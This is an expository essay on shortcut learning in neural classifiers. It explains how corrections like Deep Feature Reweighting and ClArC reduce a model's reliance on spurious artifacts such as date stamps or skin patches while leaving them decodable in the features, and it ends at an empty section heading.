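# When a corrected model still encodes the artifact: can the shortcut come back?

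## Using an artifact and encoding it: what a correction changes

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning classifier learns to rely on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. The classifier then scores well on test images where the feature still goes with the right answer and fails where it doesn't. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list known cases, including an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and a pneumonia detector that relied on chest X-ray markers that differed between hospitals. Developers who discover such a fault often repair the trained model instead of starting again. Many repairs stop the feature from affecting the predictions but leave information about it inside the network,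 where a simple test can still find it. Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough.

Suppose a classifier takes a photograph of a skin lesion and returns a probability of melanoma. Most of the melanoma photographs in its training data came from a specialist clinic whose camera prints the date in one corner, while most of the photographs of harmless moles came from family doctors whose cameras print nothing. The date stamp is an *artifact*, a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task but correlates with the label in the training data. If the trained model returns a higher probability of melanoma whenever a stamp is present, it has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label from an artifact. This example is invented, but real skin-cancer models have relied on skin markings and band-aids, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues recount in *ICON decomposition* (2026).

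The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes these definitions. A task maps input features to a target, and some subset of those features solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Relevance therefore depends on what people want the model to do. For example, a date stamp would be a good feature for a model that sorts photographs by camera. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from those that come from how the data were sampled. The date stamp comes from the sampling, so photographs from other clinics could easily lack it or show it on the harmless moles.

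A neural network's layers can be divided into two parts. The *encoder* turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the *head*, the final layer or layers, turns those features into a prediction. ResNet-50, an image network used in many of the experiments below, has 2,048 features just before its last layer, and its head is usually a single linear layer. With a linear head, the melanoma score is $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the features, $w$ is the head's weights and $b$ is a constant.

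Printing a date stamp on a photograph that had none moves its features from $z$ to $z + v$, where $v$ is the trace that the stamp leaves in the encoder's output. In a real network $v$ differs somewhat from one photograph to the next, but a single $v$ is enough for the argument here. The melanoma score changes by $w \cdot v$. This change is the model's *reliance* on the stamp, meaning how much the output changes when someone adds, removes or varies the artifact. Whether the features encode the stamp depends on $v$ but not on $w$. If $v$ is large compared with the ordinary scatter of the features, the features alone are enough to tell whether the photograph carried a stamp.

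So whether the artifact is encoded depends only on the encoder, while reliance depends on both the encoder and the head. A *correction* is any change to a trained model meant to stop it using a shortcut. It can bring reliance to zero by turning $w$ until it is perpendicular to $v$, without changing $v$. The model then has a *residual encoding*, meaning that a classifier trained on its features can still separate stamped from unstamped photographs.

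### Measuring the encoding

The standard tool is a *linear probe*. An auditor runs photographs with and without stamps through the frozen encoder, trains a linear classifier to predict from the features whether a stamp was there, and measures its accuracy on held-out photographs. If half the photographs are stamped, guessing gets 50%, so 95% accuracy means the probe can detect the stamp from the features, while 51% means it can't.

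Beating chance is a weak test, though, because a probe may well find the printed date even in a network with random, untrained weights. Such a network passes much of the image through to its features, and the date is a high-contrast mark in a fixed place. The gap in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained networks measures what training added. An even better control is a network with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs without the stamps.

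Rane and colleagues built such a control. They inserted a microscope-lens artifact into a chosen share of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, and trained ten networks on shares from 0% to 90%. The network at 0% had never seen the lens, so it could not have learned the shortcut. They then audited that network on image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's importance score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts tested, although the network was the same throughout. The problem is in the audit data, because when nearly every image with a lens is a melanoma, a probe can predict the lens well by detecting melanoma, which the network has a legitimate reason to encode.

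One defence is to balance the artifact against the label in the probe's own data. Another is to train and test the probe within one class at a time, so that it cannot infer the artifact from the label. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) uses this within-class probe as its main measure of whether an attribute remains readable. Rane and colleagues propose a third defence, ICON, which splits the variance of a layer's features into a share for each concept, given the other concepts and the label, plus a share that none of them explains. By that measure, the lens accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers of the never-biased network on every audit set.

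In their layer-by-layer comparison, the early layers of the never-biased network encoded the lens because it was in the pictures, but it dropped out from the fourth layer before the output onwards. In a network that had seen the lens on 40% of its melanoma images, the lens kept a large share all the way to the output. How strongly a network encodes an artifact thus varies with depth, so the sensible baseline for a corrected model is what a never-biased network encodes at the same layer. In the early layers, that baseline is well above zero.

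A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may store the artifact in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Rane and colleagues raise this possibility for ICON too, since it is also a linear method.

### Measuring reliance

An auditor who can add the artifact at will can easily measure reliance by comparing the model's results on the same images with and without it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Hope to Safety*, using a timestamp on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They stamped half the training images of one class, the tench (a fish). To strengthen the effect, they also stamped 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those as tench. An uncorrected VGG-16, an older image network, then classified 68.7% of clean test images correctly, but only 43.5% when every test image carried the stamp, a drop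 of about 25 points.

Other artifacts are harder to paste in and take out, and for these researchers compare groups of images. The usual test bed is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the artifact is the background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

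| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these images right, or 95%. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there the same rule would score 50% overall, and zero on landbirds over water and on waterbirds over land. *Worst-group accuracy* picks up exactly this. It is the accuracy on the label-and-artifact combination where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error, and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. (They weight the average by the group sizes in the training data, which is why it can look so healthy.)

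Worst-group figures for uncorrected models vary widely with the training recipe. In the same paper, the ordinary network scored 60.0% after long training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Lu and Ji's uncorrected ResNet-50 scored 11.8%. A gain in any figure below is therefore meaningful only against a baseline from the same paper. Worst-group figures are also unreliable when the rare groups have too few images, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation and test sets. Delzer and Bender left the validation data as skewed as the training data, and found that the shortage of rare-group images made the worst-group figure unreliable for choosing between models.

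Encoding and reliance can in principle combine in four ways. The uncorrected lesion classifier both encodes the stamp and uses it. A network may do neither, as in the late layers of the never-biased network that Rane and colleagues audited. A network cannot use the stamp without encoding it at a layer through which the whole computation passes, because the head computes its output from the features, and if they carried no trace of the stamp, the output could not change with it. An experiment that seems to find use without encoding has probably missed the encoding, for instance because the network stores the stamp nonlinearly. In the fourth case, the network encodes the artifact but does not use it. This is normal for many harmless features, and several popular corrections leave a model in this state by design.

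### What each correction changes

Deep Feature Reweighting is still the standard example of a correction that changes only the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start from a network trained normally on the skewed data and discard its last layer. From held-out images they build a small set in which all groups are equally large, keeping everything from the smallest group and sampling the others down to match. They run these images through the frozen encoder and fit a new linear head to the features by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some fall is expected because the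 mean weights groups by their training proportions, in which the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time, so a model that stops using the background loses a cue that usually worked.

The method can succeed only if the encoder already holds good features of the birds, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested that separately. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images and about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned the birds nearly as well as one trained without the correlation. They concluded that its features were mostly fine and that the fault was in its head, which put too much weight on the background.

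The correction does not change the encoder, so each photograph has the same 2,048 feature values before and after it. Any probe trained on those features, linear or not, will therefore detect the stamp as well as it did before.

An experiment is needed to show whether the new head has stopped using the artifact. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on ISIC skin images, where the artifact is a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. The patch appears on 46% of the benign training images and on no malignant ones, the reverse of the date-stamp case.

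| ISIC group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch (inserted) | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The corrected model did far better on malignant lesions but worse on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. Its accuracy on benign images still differed by 18 points between those with and without a patch. The two groups contain different photographs, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the model relies on the patch, but it gives little reason to think the reliance is zero.

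Their analysis of single neurons supports the same conclusion. On the skin images, the new head had set 96% of its weights to zero. Some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when the image had no patch, but to the patch when it had one. A linear head can drop a neuron that responds only to patches, but if a neuron responds to both, the head must keep both signals or lose both, unless other neurons cancel the patch signal.

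*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), from the same group, measures this by scoring each neuron from 0 to 1 according to the share of its activation heatmap that falls on the artifact. On skin images, reweighting a ResNet-18 raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, while the average score went from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 46% to 82% and the score fell from 0.45 to 0.42. The encoder was identical before and after, so the small differences in score presumably come from averaging over the neurons that the new head kept. Reweighting seems to work more by recombining neurons, including artifact-sensitive ones, than by discarding the artifact-sensitive ones. Heatmaps are an imperfect guide to what a neuron responds to, a limitation noted in the 2023 paper, so the scores show that much of the encoding survives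 more reliably than they measure how much.

A second family of corrections works with a direction in feature space. A *concept activation vector* is a direction that stands for a concept, here the date stamp, and $h$ is its usual symbol. One way to get it is to train a linear classifier to separate stamped from unstamped images at some layer and take the normal to its boundary. Dreyer and colleagues prefer to sum over the images how far the activations and the stamp label depart from their averages together:

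$$h = \sum_{x} (a(x) - \bar{a})(t - \bar{t})$$

Here $a(x)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer $l$, $t$ is 1 for a stamped image and 0 otherwise, and the bars mark averages. The choice of $h$ matters because a correction built on a poor $h$ acts on the wrong direction. To test different versions of $h$, the researchers pasted artifacts into images and compared each version with the average shift this caused in the activations. Their version matched the shift with a similarity above 90%, while the classifier-based versions stayed below 60%.

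Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, goes back to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) and has two original forms, both of which shift the activations along $h$. The projective variant, P-ClArC, does this at test time. For $h$ of length one, the shifted activations are

$$a'(x) = a(x) + (c - h \cdot a(x))\,h$$

where $c$ is the average of $h \cdot a(x)$ over unstamped images. Every photograph then has the same value along $h$, namely the value typical of a photograph without a stamp. No weight in the network changes. The layers up to $l$ encode the stamp as before, and the layers above it receive activations from which one direction has gone, which brings P-ClArC close to concept erasure (transforming features so that a property can no longer be read from them). If $h$ captures only part of $v$, the rest gets through.

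This correction takes little compute, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. On an ImageNet VGG-16, it raised accuracy on stamped images from 43.5% to 62.6% with hardly any loss on clean ones. But on ISIC images, where the artifact was a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values, it cut an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such corrections can hurt because the artifact's direction may be partly entangled with features the task needs.

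The augmentive variant, A-ClArC, adds the artifact instead of removing it. During a short fine-tuning, it sets every image's value along $h$ to the average for *stamped* images. The stamp then no longer separates melanoma from moles, and the layers above $l$ can learn to do without it. How much of the network changes depends on which layers the developer leaves trainable. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) compared several corrections on skin images and hand radiographs, and for each one retrained only the last dense layers, for ten epochs. Dreyer and colleagues criticise A-ClArC as indirect, because it rearranges the data in the hope that the network will rely less on the artifact, and may leave some of that reliance in place.

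Their own method, RR-ClArC (for "right reason"), targets reliance head-on. It adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \left(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network above layer $l$. The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde{f}$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation, and its product with $h$ gives the rate along the stamp direction. Squaring penalizes a change in either direction. When the term reaches zero, a small step along $h$ no longer moves the output. If $\tilde{f}$ is one linear layer with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ and the penalty is $(w \cdot h)^2$, so training turns $w$ until it is perpendicular to $h$. Deep Feature Reweighting uses balanced data for much the same purpose.

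On ImageNet with the timestamp, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on stamped images by 11 to 19 points across three architectures and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Dreyer and colleagues also report TCAV, the share of stamped images on which the gradient along $h$ is positive. An insensitive model should score near 0.5 because the gradient's sign would be random. RR-ClArC lowered ResNet-18's score from 1.00 to 0.55, whereas A-ClArC left it at 0.88. On the skin images with the hidden message, RR-ClArC lowered the same architecture's score only to 0.76, so even a direct penalty doesn't always eliminate reliance. TCAV also ignores the size of the gradient, so a score of 0.5 is compatible with some remaining sensitivity in individual cases.

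RR-ClArC requires every layer up to and including $l$ to stay frozen during the correction because, as Dreyer and colleagues explain, changing those layers would change the stamp's direction, and $h$ would no longer point along it. The method therefore has to leave the stamp encoded at layer $l$. Frozen layers compute the same activations as before, so a probe there must find exactly what it found before the correction. Above $l$, the encoding may change, depending on the architecture. Dreyer and colleagues place $l$ at the last convolutional layer. A VGG-16 has several dense layers between that layer and the output, and these could stop encoding the stamp. A ResNet-18 has only a single linear layer there, so it has no intermediate layer where the encoding could be removed.

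Keeping the stamp encoded is sometimes useful. ImageNet has a class for digital clocks, whose images share features with a printed time. A-ClArC and P-ClArC, applied to the whole network, lowered accuracy on such classes. RR-ClArC can restrict its penalty to the "tench" output, so the outputs for other classes can still depend on the same direction.

Balanced retraining changes every layer. Lu and Ji start again from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it on data in which the four groups carry equal weight, so the background doesn't predict the bird. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 11.8% to 50.3%, well short of the 81.3% they got from Deep Feature Reweighting. That ranking probably depends partly on the training recipe, because a network trained on a subset with equal-sized groups reached 89.1% in the comparison that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled. Group distributionally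 robust optimisation, or group DRO, is a related method that keeps all the images and minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst instead of the average error. Sagawa and colleagues reached 84.6% using group DRO with a strong weight penalty, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

Retraining the whole network may remove the encoding of the artifact, but nothing guarantees that it will. Training on balanced data doesn't reward using the background, but it doesn't particularly penalize encoding it either. An ImageNet-pretrained network already encodes scenery before the retraining starts. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new head to one using ordinary photographs, it scored 92% on objects cut out against black and 86% on objects pasted over random backgrounds. The available measurements, though limited, also suggest that a corrected network can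 still encode the background. Across the corrections that Lu and Ji audited, including group DRO, a probe for the background within each bird class averaged 84.6%, against 85.0% on the uncorrected network.

| Correction | What it changes | What happens to the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | The last linear layer | Identical before and after |
| P-ClArC | No weights; adds a shift at layer $l$ at test time | Identical below the shift; one direction flattened above it |
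| A-ClArC | The layers left trainable, often only the last dense ones | Identical in any layer that stays frozen |
| RR-ClArC | The layers above $l$ | Identical up to and including $l$ |
| Balanced retraining, group DRO | All layers | Free to change, with no term in the loss that removes it |

### Where a residual encoding could matter later

If $w \cdot v$ is zero, the stamp doesn't affect the model's predictions now, but it could later if the head, the encoder or the photographs change.

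Further fine-tuning changes the weights. A hospital may go on training the corrected classifier on its own photographs, and if stamps are correlated with melanoma there as well, each training step will tend to turn $w$ back towards $v$. The trace $v$ is already in place, so the model might relearn the shortcut faster than it first learned it. The argument for RR-ClArC also assumed frozen layers. Dreyer and colleagues mention in their limitations that a later round of training on clean data, with nothing frozen, is possible in principle. If the data still contained the correlation, such a round could change the stamp's direction so that the penalty no longer covers it.

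Another team may keep the encoder but replace $w$ with a new head trained for a different task, such as judging how urgently a patient needs an appointment. A Deep Feature Reweighting correction exists only in the old head's weights, so replacing that head removes the correction and leaves the new head with the uncorrected encoder. Part of an RR-ClArC correction could survive if the new head sits on top of several corrected layers, but none of it survives if the team cuts the network at layer $l$.

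Distribution shift changes the photographs but not the model's weights. A new camera may print the date larger, in yellow, or in the opposite corner. The stamp's trace in the features is then some other vector $v'$, and a head that is perpendicular to $v$ need not be perpendicular to $v'$. A vector $h$ estimated from the old stamps has the same weakness. By contrast, a change in how *often* stamps accompany melanoma does not harm a model whose reliance on the stamp is zero, because its score does not depend on whether a stamp is present.

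## The view that only reliance matters

The corrected lesion classifier gives a photograph the same score whether or not a date is stamped in its corner. According to one view, this is all a correction needs to achieve. The doctor acts on the score and never sees the 2,048 feature values, so the stamp can harm a patient only by changing the score, even if a probe can detect it in $z$. Deep Feature Reweighting, which replaces only the head, fits this view.

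People who hold the view can add that networks encode many things they never use, so a successful probe for the stamp is not evidence of a fault. They can also point out that erasing every trace of the stamp from the old features would not stop the model from relearning the shortcut from the pixels if a developer later trained it on stamped photographs.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the most recent version of the case in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, with demographic information such as sex and race in place of the date stamp. They accept that a model can use a patient's group as a shortcut and call this a genuine threat. But they argue that a model doesn't necessarily perform worse for some groups because its features reveal the group. If a disease is more common in one group, features that describe only the disease will also carry information about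 the group.

Suppose half the photographs of skin lesions have a stamp, and melanoma appears in 80% of the stamped ones and 10% of the others. Even if an encoder recorded only whether the lesion was a melanoma, a probe could correctly tell whether a photograph had a stamp 85% of the time. To get features that carry no information about the stamp, a developer would have to throw away information about melanoma.

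Parikh and colleagues use a known bound to show how much accuracy this would cost. If predictions are independent of the group, the classifier must flag the same share $q$ of each group as diseased. A group in which a share $\pi$ really has the disease then has an error rate of at least $|\pi - q|$, so for two groups

$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

In the example, the error rates on stamped and unstamped photographs would have to add up to at least 70 percentage points, for example 35% on each.

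A within-class probe like Lu and Ji's cannot infer the stamp from the diagnosis, but it can still predict the stamp from harmless features. Parikh and colleagues describe a disease that is more severe in one group than in another. Likewise, if the specialist clinic sees more advanced melanomas, features that describe a tumour's stage will help to separate stamped melanomas from unstamped ones. So a good model will often contain some decodable information about the artifact. This doesn't necessarily explain all of the encoding that remains after Deep Feature Reweighting, because the encoder may also respond to the printed digits themselves.

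### Properties that networks encode without using

The evidence that networks encode things they don't use comes largely from language research. Researchers often trained a probe on a model's features, found that it could recover the tense of a sentence, for example, and inferred that the model relied on tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained sentence encoders on these pairs, and trained the same architectures on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze the encoders and trained a small neural network to predict from the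 features whether a verb was past or present.

The probe did about equally well after either kind of training. With the simplest encoder, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, it reached 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training, against 50% for guessing. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular showed the same pattern.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense on the simplest encoder fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task on strings of letters and inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half of them. A probe could detect the letter well above chance but was less accurate on smaller networks, so networks may keep useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

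These networks show that a model can encode a feature without using it, but they had never used tense as a shortcut. The corrected lesion classifier did once use the stamp, and this may have strengthened its encoding of the stamp. Rane and colleagues found something similar for the microscope lens, which remained prominent up to the output only in networks trained on biased data.

Testing whether a trained model uses a property that could help it requires changing the property and measuring the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property in BERT's features, projected out the directions this classifier used, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common value. They then measured how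 well BERT still predicted words. Because any damage to the features might hurt prediction, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the most common value | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
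| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect phrase boundaries, yet removing this information from the model's representations did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the task, although six data points are too few to rule out a correlation.

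The result for phrase boundaries is limited because it comes from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random removal did. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. A network may therefore not need a property in its last layer because it has already used it in an earlier one. An auditor of the lesion classifier can avoid this problem by printing a stamp on the photograph itself, so that the change passes through every layer.

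Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found a fault in the removal method when they repeated the BERT experiment for three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of the properties, the original method reduced word prediction accuracy less than removing the same number of random directions did. With grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 8.7% after the targeted removal and to 4.7% after the random one. The method had destroyed most of the features. They then tried two more precise methods, including LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property. After LEACE, accuracy was 86.8% for grammatical relations, 71.0% for fine-grained parts of speech and 90.2% for coarse ones, while random removal left it near 94%. BERT does use grammar, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested.

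Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. The fault they found probably doesn't undermine the phrase-boundary result, since removing too much makes a property look more important than it is, and phrase boundaries looked unimportant.

Other researchers have since found the same gap between encoding and use in newer networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) covers small networks that process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, its distance from other brackets and which bracket was on top of the stack (the most recent one still open). Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's access to the top of the stack made performance collapse. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*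 (2026) reports similar results for networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Removing the directions that probes found often hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network's state that represented the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. This supports the argument from reliance, because it suggests that an auditor who wants to know what a model uses should test that directly.

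A model may not use a cue even if the cue correlates strongly with a label in its training data. In the standard sentence-pair data, for example, the word "never" often goes with contradiction. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated test of whether a given classifier relies on such cues. One language model proposes cues as small programs, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a label. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove each cue without changing the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probabilities move. BERT relied on nine of ten cues, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, relied on six. In sentiment classification, they found no cue that the models relied on, and correcting for the unused cues did not help, which is a practical reason to measure reliance before correcting anything.

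### Race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging has had the same dispute. One group of researchers trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, found that patients' race could be decoded from the networks' features, and concluded that such models were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, replied that this test could not support the conclusion, because two tasks can share features and weight them differently. For example, the features that a network uses to sort objects by colour may also reveal their shape, even though the network doesn't use shape to sort them. They consider a model that encodes race without using it potentially safe.

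They trained a linear probe for race on the frozen features of four networks, using 127,118 scans from CheXpert, a collection of X-rays. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the encoder was trained | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
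| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not at all (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to detect race in them, yet the probe did as well on its features as on those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserved a good deal of the information, so the table also supports the argument that the artifact is in the input anyway.

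To study whether a network uses the information it encodes, Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original. The direction in feature space that best separated sick from healthy patients was perpendicular to the directions that best separated the racial groups. This resembles the geometry of a successful correction, where $w$ is perpendicular to $v$.

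They did not claim that reliance was zero. After they balanced the test data for age, race and how common the disease was, the models still detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) less well in Black patients. They also found a statistical association between race and the model's output for that condition. They warn that their visual method could miss weak effects. Race is also much harder to study than a date stamp, because researchers cannot add it to an X-ray or remove it and then compare the scores.

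Researchers still disagree about what such encoding means. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that a large chest X-ray model strongly encodes demographic information, and suggests that this could explain why it underdiagnoses some groups. Its evidence for the encoding is a linear probe on frozen features, a test that Glocker and colleagues had shown does not settle whether a model uses the information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that how strongly a model encodes a patient's demographics barely predicts whether an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data. That supports treating encoding and harm separately, although erasing the demographic information did reduce age-related gaps in underdiagnosis, which suggests that the diagnostic models had been using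 some of it.

### A cue that is easy to decode and supposedly harmless

If encoding alone is a poor guide to harm, a better measure might tell harmful encoding from harmless encoding. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper, proposes one. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, as classifiers on data where cues predicted the label in up to 99% of examples. Two cues were artificially added to a task that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. In one, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third occurs naturally in the sentence-pair task, where a second sentence that shares many words with the first often follows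 from it.

Every tenth of the way through training, Singh fitted two linear probes at each layer, one for the task label and one for the cue. Entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors $w_c$ and $w_s$:

$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

A value of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they are parallel. Singh hypothesizes that a cue does the most harm when its direction aligns with the task's in the deeper layers. A cue with a perpendicular direction would be easy to decode but unlikely to drive the predictions.

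Singh tested this by adding an alignment penalty to the training loss and comparing the results with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap in the table below is accuracy on test examples that all pair the cue with its usual label, minus accuracy on clean examples. For word overlap, the clean examples are a set in which overlap doesn't predict the label. In all these runs, the cue was present or agreed with the label in 99% of the training examples.

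| Cue | Model | Clean accuracy | Gap | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 13.0 | 2.6 |

Without the penalty, the final entanglement for capital letters was 0.28 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma. For the speaker prefix it was 0.0072 and 0.0085, although the probe could detect the prefix perfectly or almost perfectly. The penalty helped with the other two cues but not with the prefix. Singh concludes that what matters is whether a cue's direction aligns with the task's, and treats the prefix as a control in which the cue is available but does little damage.

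But the models clearly do rely on the prefix. Llama scores 86.0% on clean sentences and 14.0 points higher, or 100%, on sentences with the usual prefix, so adding the prefix changes its answer on at least 14% of the sentences. In separate runs that varied how often the cue appeared, the prefix gap reached 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma. The prefix gaps in the table are also about as large as those for word overlap, which Singh counts as an entangled cue.

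The near-zero entanglement values are not stable either. In the plots of entanglement during training, the prefix on Llama lies between about 0.09 and 0.15, about the same range as word overlap. The main results use a single random seed, and an appendix plots three more, labelled as illustrative, without a table of values. The clean accuracy of the capital-letter and word-overlap models also rises by exactly 10.0 points with the penalty in all four cases. This is a strange coincidence for separate training runs and a good reason to replicate the results.

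A model with low entanglement could still rely on the prefix, because entanglement doesn't depend on the head's weights. Suppose $w_c$ and $w_s$ are perpendicular and the head's weights are $w = w_c + w_s$. The score then depends on both the sentiment and the prefix, since $w \cdot w_s = \|w_s\|^2 > 0$. Training on data in which the prefix predicts the label 99% of the time would likely produce such weights.

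Singh's results do support the weaker claim that how easily a probe can decode a cue is a poor guide to how much harm the cue causes. The probe detected the prefix almost perfectly, yet on both models the prefix did less than half the damage that capital letters did. The results also show why someone who holds that only reliance matters should measure it by changing the cue in the input. An indirect measure taken from the features made the prefix look harmless.

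### What the argument takes for granted

The argument from reliance assumes that someone has measured reliance correctly, on the inputs the model will receive. Checking only the predicted class can miss it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always predicts the same class even though one of its scores reveals the hidden property exactly. In the lesion classifier, a stamp might raise the model's predicted probability of melanoma from 10% to 30%. With a threshold of 50%, the diagnosis never changes, so the model seems not to use the stamp. If the hospital later lowers the threshold to 20% to catch more cancers, it will start sending patients with harmless moles for biopsies because of the stamp. An auditor should therefore compare the scores themselves.

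The choice of test images also matters, because a model that doesn't respond to the auditor's stamps may still respond to stamps from a new camera. An average can also hide reliance that affects only some images, such as those of faint lesions whose own features barely affect the score.

The argument also assumes that the model stays as it is, but a new head or further training can change what it relies on. Ravichander and colleagues, who did much to discredit probes as evidence of use, still say that a probe gives useful information about what a model's features contain when people reuse those features for something else.

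The claim that a later model could learn the artifact afresh holds if the developer continues training every layer, because the stamps are still in the photographs, though relearning might not take as long as it did the first time. The claim fails if the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a new head. That head receives only the features, and if they carry no trace of the stamp, it cannot learn the shortcut from any number of stamped photographs.

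## The view that a remaining encoding is a risk

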